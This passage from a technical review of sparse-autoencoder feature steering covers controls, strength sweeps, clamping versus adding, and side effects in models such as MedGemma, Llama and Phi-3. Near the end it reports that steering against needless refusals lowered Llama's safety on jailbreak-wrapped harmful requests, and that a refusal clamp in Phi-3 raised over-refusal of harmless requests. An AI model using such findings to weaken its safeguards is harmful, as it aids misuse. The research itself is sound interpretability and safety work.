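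However, steering with a random direction can also change the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo with a direction taken from a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, and used a random direction as a control. The random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering at the second-highest of six strengths, and by 7.8 points at the highest. The probe direction still had a clear effect against this control. At the second-highest strength, it raised the outcome by 23.7 points, and lowered it by 17.8 points when reversed. But the paper used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

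Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random vectors, which lengthened the residual stream by a factor of about 1.5 and reduced lexical diversity by about a third. They then suppressed three Qwen features together, with a combined push of nearly the same length as the random vectors. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed grammatical but lost their content, with placeholder words in place of ingredients and tools. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 replies (9.7%), compared with 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) for the random vectors.

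This complicates the usual interpretation of the random-vector control. The three features had a much larger effect than random vectors, but the effect was damage, and their labels (philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder) don't explain why a soup recipe would lose its ingredients. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions overlap little with any particular direction the model uses, so a real feature can easily be more disruptive. A larger effect than the control therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the direction, but the label still has to be checked against the text the model writes when steered.

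### A matched feature in a medical model

A second feature from the same SAE is a stricter control than a random vector, because it is also a direction the SAE found in the model's activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used this control in MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. They studied answer flips, where the model gives opposite yes-or-no answers to two phrasings of the same question about the same chest X-ray.

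Some of the flips between "yes" and "no" when a question was rephrased were traced to feature 3818 at layer 17 of 34. Its activation was about 280 to 386 for formal clinical questions and below 50 for casual ones. The model tended to answer formal questions more conservatively, so a formal paraphrase could turn a "yes" into a "no". Clamping the feature to zero removes its contribution for either phrasing.

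The control was feature 11042, whose activation predicted flips no better than chance. Its mean activation was 289, compared with 302 for feature 3818, so clamping it to zero removes a vector of similar size if the two features' decoder directions have the same length.

| Clamp at zero, MIMIC-CXR questions | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% |
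| Control feature 11042 | 15.4% | 78.1% |

Clamping feature 3818 cut flips by 31% in relative terms. The control did not significantly change flips or any other measure, so removing a large feature at this layer is not enough to reduce flips. Simultaneously clamping five other features that predicted flips lowered the flip rate only to 14.1%.

A lower flip rate could still be degradation, since a model that answers "no" to everything never flips. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is evidence against such a collapse but doesn't fully rule out a drift towards one answer. Tests that changed the image give better evidence. With the clamp, swapping in another patient's X-ray changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, up from 30.8%. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image left the answer unchanged in 63.1% of cases, down from 66.4%. The clamped model therefore depended slightly more on the image, whereas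 a drift towards one answer would have made it depend less.

The result rests on one matched control feature, and ten or twenty would show how much such controls vary. The authors also found feature 3818 by studying flips on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset in the table, so their test on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, is more independent. There the clamp lowered flips from 42.4% to 33.8%, while a control clamp gave 42.2%. Other features are also involved, since four whose activations changed strongly between phrasings each reduced flips by at least 18%.

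The clamp's success is stronger evidence than a null result would have been. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already linked to it. Other features can carry the same behaviour, so it may persist when one is removed. Amplification avoids this problem because it adds a signal, but it shows only what a feature can do when an experimenter forces it to activate.

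### The opposite sign

A push along $-d_f$ should reverse the intended effect, as it did for Claude's code-error feature, but often not the damage. To measure how much of a change reverses, let $F(s)$ be the rate of the behaviour at signed strength $s$. Equal pushes in the two directions, together with the unsteered rate, separate the change into two parts:

$$\text{reversing part} = \frac{F(s) - F(-s)}{2}, \qquad \text{shared part} = \frac{F(s) + F(-s)}{2} - F(0)$$

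Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests without steering. If the positive push gives 55% and the negative push gives 21%, the reversing part (half the difference between the two rates) is 17 points and the shared part (their average minus the unsteered rate) is −2, which looks like steering. If the pushes give 25% and 23%, the reversing part is 1 point and the shared part is −16, which looks like damage. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures steering effects with the same subtraction, divided by the size of the step. Its steps are only a quarter of the standard deviation of the feature's score, so the model stays close to its normal state.

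This control only works for a behaviour that steering can both increase and decrease. An unsteered model almost never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks for a recipe, so a negative push has nothing to reduce. Prompts about San Francisco would make a better test. Steering can also damage the model more in one direction than the other, and some of that damage is then counted in the part of the effect that reverses with the sign.

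The opposite sign means a negative push on the same feature. The evidence suggests that amplifying another feature whose label sounds like the opposite is a poor substitute. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose features can take negative values. One such feature steered the model in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite features from an ordinary SAE did not. They also found in a blinded audit that the two sides of a feature rarely had recognizably opposite meanings. A negative push on a "formal language" feature may therefore not produce casual language, and that alone doesn't refute the label.

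Sign errors in the code can produce false failures in steering tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAE features in a toy model where the true features were known. The matching step ignored sign, so an SAE feature could be matched to a true feature that pointed the opposite way. The first version of the steering test pushed every SAE feature in the positive direction, which was wrong for the reversed ones.

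### Prompts where nothing should happen

A specific intervention should leave some prompts unaffected. The toy-model audit measures specificity by switching on one true feature, zeroing the matching SAE feature, and dividing the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A high ratio means that the edit mainly affected the intended output. General damage would produce a ratio near 1.

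Language models have no list of true features, so researchers have to choose suitable prompts. To test a clamp at zero, they need prompts where the feature is active but should not affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested 158 cases in which MedGemma had answered consistently across phrasings. Removing the change in feature 3818 between phrasings moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by 0.03 on average, compared with 1.31 in the 158 cases where its answer flipped between phrasings. But this edit subtracts only the difference in activation between the two phrasings. If that difference was small in the consistent cases, the edit could not have had much effect. Matching the two groups on the size of the difference would make the test stronger.

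Testing amplification requires a different kind of prompt, because strong amplification may bring the concept into any open-ended reply. Questions with fixed answers, such as arithmetic, are more informative. If a model steered toward bridges mentions them but still gets the sum right, that shows steering, whereas a wrong sum suggests damage. Drops in standard benchmark scores measure this damage on a larger scale.

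### Equal shifts in the output

Two vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. A stricter comparison therefore makes the disturbance itself equal. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unsteered next-token probabilities $p_0$ and the steered ones $p_s$:

$$D = \sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_s(w)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is in nats per token. At 0.05 nats, the steered model assigns about 5% less probability on average to the tokens that the unsteered model would write, since $e^{-0.05}$ is 0.95. The experimenter adjusts the strength of each control until its divergence equals that of the feature before comparing behaviour.

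Successful steering has to change the probabilities on prompts about the target behaviour, so limiting divergence on those prompts would count a feature's intended effect against it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matches the divergence on unrelated prompts instead. Its steering vectors come from contrasting examples of a behaviour, not from an SAE, but the same control applies to both. Across 109 settings, the vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. The paper compared them with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that caused equal divergence on unrelated prompts. All three had effects near zero. Each comparison used only 20 sampled directions, enough to estimate an average but too few for a precise significance test at a single setting.

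The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compare methods mainly at a divergence of 0.05 nats from each method's unsteered reconstruction. They caution that equal divergence does not guarantee equally specific effects.

### SAEs with random parts

The controls so far test one feature at a time. A more basic doubt is that an SAE with partly random directions might pass the same tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their weights held at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions and another froze the encoder. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

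These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the standard metrics. For how well a language model could interpret the features, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to a model's knowledge. A good score on these metrics is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

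The result is less damaging to steering experiments than it may first appear. Directions in the third baseline can still change considerably during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Everything else about the baseline's features is also trained. A benchmark average also doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningless, since the matched control in *PSF-Med* would have come out differently if all large features at that layer had the same effect.

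A useful baseline for a steering study is an SAE with frozen random directions, trained on the same activations as the ordinary SAE. The experimenter can select a feature from it by the same procedure and steer with that feature. If it works as well as the feature from the ordinary SAE, the effect may be due more to the selection procedure than to the learned direction.

### From pattern to verdict

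No single control separates steering from every kind of damage. The table gives the most reasonable interpretation of common patterns of results, assuming the experimenter has checked the code and measured behaviour over all outputs.

| Observed pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The intended behaviour appears in fluent, relevant replies; random and matched controls do little; the opposite sign reverses the effect where it can | Steering, with good support for the label |
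| The concept word appears more often, but the text loops or ignores the question | Degradation |
| The behaviour rises among outputs that pass the filter but not among all outputs | No evidence of steering; the filter may explain the rise |
| The same change appears with the SAE in place and no feature altered | Damage from the reconstruction error |
| Random directions of equal length have about the same effect | General disturbance |
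| The feature beats random directions, but a matched feature does equally well | An effect of disturbing directions the model uses, not specific to this feature |
| Positive and negative pushes change the behaviour in the same direction | Probably damage |
| The feature ruins unrelated tasks far more than random directions do, with no readable effect | The model depends on the direction; the label has no support |
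| The text is fluent and the effect is specific, but the label does not predict it | Steering with a wrong or incomplete label |
| Amplification works, but zero-ablation changes nothing on prompts where the feature is active | The feature can cause the behaviour; other features may normally do so too |
| Nothing changes until the text breaks | No working range found for this feature at this layer |

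## What happens at one layer as the clamp gets stronger

In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, outcomes at one layer ranged from no effect to breakdown. The experimenter added the decoder direction of a layer-15 feature, scaled by a series of coefficients. At each coefficient, the model answered 50 everyday requests from the public AlpacaEval dataset, sampling at temperature 1 and writing up to 256 tokens.

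Each answer received six scores. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gave the three AxBench ratings. The other three were computed without a judge: how improbable the text was under the unsteered model, the share of repeated three-word sequences, and how often "eiffel" appeared. Repetition was a good, easily computed measure of damage, and its correlation with both the fluency and instruction ratings was −0.9. Counting "eiffel" was a poor substitute for the concept rating (a correlation of 0.45), partly because the model could refer to the tower without naming it.

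### Three regimes and a narrow working range

At low coefficients the steered model behaved like the original, with a concept rating of zero and instruction and fluency ratings close to 2. When the coefficient reached around half the typical residual length, the concept rating rose and the other two dropped abruptly. At higher coefficients the concept rating fell again because the model produced strings such as "E E E E" instead of writing about the tower. The best coefficient is given in the write-up as about half the residual length, which would be 7.5, and also as about twice the feature's maximum activation, which would be 9.5. It is probably between the two.

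The experimenter then fixed the coefficient at its best value and ran a larger test on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The average ratings were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the average steering score was 0.44. Since the lowest steering score above zero is 1, at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored zero. An unsteered model instructed in its system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer averaged 1.67. Other kinds of steering vectors also produce lower-quality text than prompting does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

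Many of these failures may come from using one coefficient for every prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11, but at 8 its answer leaned at most faintly towards French food and culture. A coefficient between 8 and 11 may not suit both prompts. The average curve over 50 prompts therefore mixes broken answers with answers that steering has not yet changed, so its peak is probably lower than the peak for a typical single prompt.

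### The feature's share of the direction

The rescaling step at the start of each layer explains part of this curve, because it makes the layer respond to the residual vector's direction and not its length. As before, a perpendicular push of relative strength $r$ gives the feature a share of $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and it also turns the vector by an angle of $\arctan r$.

| Relative strength | Coefficient at layer 15 | Angle turned | Feature's share | Original content's share |
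|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.73 | 11 | 36° | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 15 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 45 | 72° | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 150 | 84° | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The formula predicts that increasing the strength eventually has almost no further effect. Increasing the coefficient from 0.1 to 1 raises the feature's share from 0.10 to 0.71, while increasing it from 3 to 10 raises the share by only about 0.05. Past a few residual lengths, the next layer receives almost the same input regardless of the coefficient or the prompt.

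A strong push also weakens the effect of later layers. Each one normalizes its input to a standard length, so its output stays roughly as large as usual, but that output is added to a much longer vector. At a relative strength of 3, the vector is 3.2 times its normal length, and each later layer's contribution counts for about a third of what it did. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the coefficient grows without limit, the logits at every edited position approach the logit-lens reading of the decoder direction. The lens only estimates a feature's effect at moderate strength, but it gives the exact output in the limit. The prompt has no influence there, so the model draws every token from the same distribution. The result is a loop if one token dominates that distribution, or a jumble of words if it is spread over many tokens.

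The formula doesn't explain why nothing visible happens until about half a residual length, because the share rises smoothly and fastest at the very start. It also doesn't explain why Llama breaks down so early. At a coefficient of 11, the original content still has a share of 0.81, but one of the two prompts already produces gibberish. The formula leaves out that loops probably reinforce themselves, since repeated words become easy to predict. It also assumes a perpendicular push of one typical relative strength, but the actual overlap and residual length vary from token to token.

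### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study moderate strengths, using a simplified model without the rescaling step. Their steering vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in the other contexts. Steering at strength $\alpha$ then changes the original probability $p_0(z)$ to

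$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_w p_0(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}}$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current probability-weighted average of $M$ over all tokens. Steering raises this average because it shifts probability to tokens with a high $M$. A token with a moderately high $M$ therefore gains probability at first, then loses it once the average exceeds its $M$. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

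| Strength | Ordinary word ($M=0$) | "Paris" ($M=2$) | "Eiffel" ($M=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

A strength of around 2 would be usable here, because the concept is likely to appear and ordinary words are still probable enough to form a sentence. The strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on its starting probability, which varies with the prompt. This is consistent with the difference between 8 and 11 in Llama.

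Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in eleven real language models. Of the tokens that became most likely at high strength, most rose in probability to a peak and then declined, while a few kept rising. The theory also predicts that cross-entropy, the model's average loss on ordinary text, grows with the square of the strength near zero, so halving a weak push cuts the increase in loss to a quarter. Experiments on a million tokens of web text showed this U-shape around zero, followed by a plateau at high strength, which the limit above implies.

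The theory fits the Eiffel Tower sweep less well in one respect. It predicts that the total probability of the target concept only increases, but the concept rating in Llama fell at high coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found occasional exceptions like this, where the most likely token was a punctuation mark. In Llama, the most likely token was apparently the fragment "E", which a judge doesn't accept as a reference to the tower. In Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues found that the concept rating rose and then fell with increasing strength in the earlier layers they tested, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. The instruction rating fell throughout.

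The formula for $p_\alpha$ covers steering vectors computed from averages over contrasting texts, and the paper leaves SAE features to future work. The limit at high strength also applies to SAE decoder directions, because it requires only adding a fixed, non-zero vector at every position.

### Why weak pushes seem to do nothing

The ratings can show a threshold even if the model responds smoothly. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Eiffel" a probability of 1 in 100,000, and steering at full strength multiplies its odds by 100,000. If the logit rises in proportion to the strength, half strength multiplies the odds by the square root of 100,000, about 316, and the word appears roughly once in 300 tokens. At quarter strength, it appears about once in 5,600 tokens. With answers of at most 256 tokens, a judge would usually see no mention at quarter strength, an occasional mention at half strength,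 and constant mentions at full strength.

There is also evidence that models actively absorb small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifted the activation after the first layer of models such as OLMo-7B from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed within a region around each prompt's activation, but changed sharply at the boundary between regions. Models with random weights had no such regions. The regions formed during training, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

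These flat regions are wider in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) turns the residual vector towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. The directions tested include SAE decoder directions, random directions and directions built from contrasting prompts. The paper describes models as more sensitive to some directions than to others, and the flat regions as more pronounced when more layers lie between the edit and the measurement. A push of the same relative strength could therefore be inside the flat region for one feature and well outside it for another.

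Small pushes up and down also have different effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that setting an active feature to zero affected a model much more than doubling its activation, although both edits have the same length. Rescaling alone would make ablation only moderately stronger than doubling. If a feature makes up 30% of the residual length and the rest is perpendicular to it, ablation lowers its share from 0.30 to 0, a change of 0.30, and doubling raises it to 0.53, a change of 0.23.

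*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering works by moving an activation from one basin, a region the model tends to return to, into a neighbouring one. This suggests choosing a separate strength for each token, just large enough to reach the low point of the next basin. The paper compares this method with a fixed strength, and with an ideal case that picks the best strength for each token with hindsight, on the task of making a model continue English text in Chinese. Even the ideal case fails on some tokens, mainly those in the middle of a word, because no strength makes the model switch language there. Tuning a fixed strength would therefore not remove all of its failures.

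The Eiffel Tower sweep measured only finished answers, so we can't use it to distinguish a flat region from the effect of sampling. Plotting the logit of "Eiffel" against strength would help. A steady rise from zero strength would suggest sampling, while a flat stretch followed by a jump would suggest absorption. The divergence between steered and unsteered probabilities would be less informative, because it starts out flat in any smooth model.

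### Clamping against adding

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping the feature instead of adding it at the best coefficient produced more references to the tower, both in the judge's ratings and in the count of "eiffel", with no loss in fluency or instruction following. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma. The table gives their steering scores over 500 concepts per layer. For the last column, they raised the feature's activation to the clamp value only where it was lower.

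| Model and layer | Adding | Clamping | Clamping upwards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.090 |

The paper reports averages of 0.165 for adding and 0.088 for clamping, though the four clamping scores average 0.093. The gap narrows in the larger model. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, clamping won 49.2% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with adding, which is practically a tie.

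The gap in the smaller model is surprisingly large, given that the two methods differ only on tokens where the feature is already active. If clamping helped in Llama by keeping the feature from reaching extreme values on those tokens, as the Eiffel Tower write-up suggests, it should mainly have improved fluency and reduced repetition, but it improved the concept rating instead.

The algebra of the standard clamp gives little support to the write-up's other suggestion, that the model may activate "suppressor" features that work against the push and that a clamp overcomes them. Suppose suppression lowers the feature's own activation from 6 to 2. Clamping at 10 still gives 10, while adding 10 gives 12 instead of 16, so the feature is still weaker under the clamp. If suppression pushes the encoder's reading below zero, the activation is zero and both methods add the same vector. Neither method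 can correct for suppression in later layers. A clamp could overcome suppression only if it measured the feature's current amount by projecting the residual vector onto the decoder direction. That projection can be negative, in which case the clamp would add more than the nominal amount.

In the Gemma results, the upward-only version of clamping scored no better overall, which suggests that the harm doesn't come from pulling down a feature that is rightly active. Differences in the search for the best strength may explain a little of the gap between clamping and adding. Wu and colleagues tried 14 multiples of the feature's maximum activation for each method, from 0.2 to 5 for adding and from 0.4 to 100 for clamping. Only seven of the clamping values were 4 or lower, compared with 13 for adding. A narrow working range is easier to miss when the values are further apart, though this is unlikely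 to have lowered the score by more than half.

Wu and colleagues also report that very small clamp values had much the same effect as very large ones, raising the concept rating and lowering the instruction rating. This is odd because a correct clamp at a small value should do almost nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. The equations in the paper's appendix suggest a possible cause. They calculate the current activation as the product of the encoder weights and the residual vector, without the encoder's bias or the JumpReLU that sets low values to zero. If the code does the same, it subtracts a non-zero number even where the feature is inactive, so the push doesn't shrink to nothing as the clamp value approaches zero. The equations may just be shorthand, and the published code would show whether they are.

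The two comparisons also differ in answer length. Wu and colleagues generated up to 128 tokens, and the Eiffel Tower comparison allowed 512. In a longer answer, the feature has more time to become active on its own, so the methods can diverge more. The Gemma result covers far more concepts than the Llama result, which rests on one hand-picked feature and noisy ratings, but neither justifies a general rule. A fair comparison would match the average length of the vector each method adds per token, because the clamp is the weaker edit at the same nominal setting.

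### Strength that fades during the answer

A constant push acts on the five-hundredth token as strongly as on the first, although by then the text itself may be keeping the model on the subject. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering of SAE features in Gemma 2 models often produced loops such as "Since Since Since". His alternative reduces the coefficient at each generation step $t$:

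$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

After adding the vector, he rescales the result to the length of the original residual vector. The next layer rescales its input anyway, so this step doesn't change what that layer computes. But later layers now add their outputs to a residual vector of normal length, so they keep their usual influence on it.

For mathematical reasoning in Gemma-2-2B, Xie used a steering weight of 600 and a $k$ of 3 or 4, and states that the coefficient falls to 1 after about eight or nine steps. This fits a starting strength $\alpha$ of 600 with $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$. (The paper prints the 600 as $\omega$, but then the push would vanish after one step.) With these values, the coefficients for the first five steps are 600, 75, 22, 9.4 and 4.8, so more than four fifths of the total push comes at the first step.

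Xie remarks that steering a reasoning feature works much like appending a guiding token to the prompt. The arithmetic makes this plausible, since the method adds one strong signal at the start, which later tokens can attend to, and steers very little after that. This suits a feature that starts step-by-step reasoning, but it may work less well for the Eiffel Tower, where the aim is to keep the subject present throughout an unrelated answer.

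Some of the loops under constant steering may come from the decoding method. Xie ran the models at a temperature of zero or close to it, so they nearly always chose the most likely token. Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that this can make text repetitive even without steering. A higher temperature might therefore have reduced the loops without a fading push.

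### Temperature and repetition penalties

The Eiffel Tower experiment also tested a lower temperature (0.5 instead of 1) and a repetition penalty of 1.1, without changing the steering strength. These changes reduced repetition and improved fluency, while the concept and instruction ratings stayed about as high.

Temperature divides every logit before the model converts them into probabilities. At 0.5 this squares the odds between any two tokens, so a token that was 50 times less likely than another becomes 2,500 times less likely. Stray tokens that would derail a sentence almost disappear, but tokens that were already likely to be chosen become even more likely, which favours loops. The repetition penalty counters loops by lowering the logits of tokens that the model has already used. In its usual form it divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a logit of 20 becomes 18.2 and the token's odds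 fall by a factor of about 6. The experimenter describes the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Wu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and used no penalty because they considered this closer to how people normally use language models. A penalty is an easy way to improve a steered model meant for practical use, but it has a drawback in studies of how strength affects a model, because it suppresses the most visible sign that a push is too strong. The working range will therefore look wider with a penalty. Two studies that differ in this setting can find that breakdown starts at different strengths even if the model's internal response is the same.

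### One strength for all features, or one for each

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much calibration matters in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with an unrelated SAE feature, such as one for cooking terms during a question about tidying closets. A judge model scored how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 100. For every feature, they searched for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 on average. This makes all features equally disruptive, whatever their decoder directions do inside the model.

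When each feature had its own strength, Llama-3.3-70B broke off and started again in 7.4% of its answers. When another experiment applied the same strength to all features, at each of ten levels, restarts peaked at 2.7%. The paper's explanation is that one shared strength turns some answers into gibberish and doesn't affect others, leaving few features in the range where a restart can happen.

When a behaviour appears only within a narrow range of strengths, and that range differs between features, any single strength will work for only some of the features. Testing many features at one strength therefore gives the number that work there, which could easily be mistaken for the number that work at some strength. Using relative strength corrects for differences in decoder and residual length, but not for differences in how sensitive the model is to each direction.

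### Answers that recover partway through

The restarts make a strength curve harder to interpret. In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the steering stayed on throughout.

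Such recoveries are rare. The 70B model restarted and improved its score in 3.8% of 4,877 answers, and the four smaller Llama and Gemma models did so in under 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The 70B model was the only large one in the study, so its higher rate could be due to its training as much as its size. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it missed answers that drifted back to the subject without comment.

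Recovery, like steering, rose and then fell as strength increased. In the sweep with a shared strength, it was most common slightly below the average calibrated strength. At lower strengths the model had little to recover from, and at higher strengths the text became repetitive before the model could correct itself.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so the restart doesn't require the model to detect interference inside itself, even though the name "endogenous resistance" suggests that it does. In one control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of steered answers to the unsteered model as if it had written that text. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Steering therefore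 makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed.

The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 episodes, the paper compares three continuations written under the same steering. Continuations with no preceding text scored 8.7 for relevance, those that followed an on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. The paper attributes about half the improvement to on-topic context and the rest to something else, perhaps the wording of the correction or an internal mechanism. But it defines an episode of resistance as a restart that improved the answer. If the 447 episodes were chosen by that definition, the 54.5 is an average over successes only, while the other two averages include failures. Selection could then account for part of the unexplained half.

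Some of the effect seems to depend on specific features. Twenty-six features activated differently on matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Clamping all of them to zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activations slightly raised the share with a successful restart, to 4.2%. Most restarts still occurred with the 26 features clamped to zero, so these features contribute to recovery but aren't essential to it.

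Recovery, at 3.8%, is too rare to explain why steering fails on so many prompts in the smaller models. It could matter more when the model is instructed to stay on topic, which raised restarts in the 70B model to 31.7%. An experimenter who rates only whole answers would then record a mixture of concept and instruction at strengths where the model switches from one to the other partway through an answer. Rating the answer in segments, at a constant strength, would show the switch.

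## What a working clamp costs on other tasks

A clamp can produce fluent text about the intended concept and still make the model perform worse. Researchers amplified a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and asked it for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The model answered that "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created the Turtles. This answer is false, but it could still score well on fluency, instruction following and concept because it is grammatical, responds to the question and brings in philosophy.

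Fluency is an easy test because most tokens in a text are easy to predict, while a correct answer often depends on a few that are not. Suppose a clamp gives each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A reader might not notice the errors in an essay. But if a calculation takes 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it, only about 37% of such calculations will be correct ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

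### Three kinds of specificity

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity by what the steering should leave unchanged. They measure each as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score. They study steering that reduces needless refusals. The last column of the table adapts their tests to a clamp that increases refusals.

| Kind | What should stay the same | Test when reducing refusals | Test when increasing refusals |
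|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Knowledge and maths benchmarks | The same benchmarks |
| Control | Behaviour close to the target | The model still refuses harmful requests | The model still answers harmless requests |
| Robust | The same close behaviour on unusual or adversarial prompts | The model still refuses harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak | The model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process |

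A steering method can pass the first two tests and fail the third. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five methods made the model answer 4 to 10 percentage points more of the harmless requests that it tended to refuse. None significantly lowered its benchmark scores, and most hardly changed its safety on plain harmful requests. But when a jailbreak prompt preceded the harmful request, the safety score fell by between 0.19 and 0.30, from 0.55. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreak prompts move the model's activations towards those for harmless requests, so steering the model to answer harmless requests also affects its response to harmful requests that follow a jailbreak prompt.

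These methods use steering vectors and other learned directions. Goyal and Daumé left out SAE features because earlier results with them were mixed. Their numbers therefore don't show what a clamp would do, but the three tests still apply to clamps.

### A refusal clamp in Phi-3 Mini

The philosophy example comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper mainly about making Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. The researchers trained SAEs at six depths and steered at layer 6 of 32 because the SAE there had by far the lowest training loss. They added the reconstruction error back in these experiments, a step that is optional in the paper's general description of the clamp.

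To find a feature to clamp, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature at 12, because the model's text had mostly begun to change above 10 in preliminary runs. They tested each clamp on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and feature 22373 produced the most refusals of harmful requests. For the main tests they clamped it at 10, which they considered the best balance, and at 12, which gave the most refusals.

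The table gives the results in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
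| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing with the clamp at 10, but only one quarter with it at 12.

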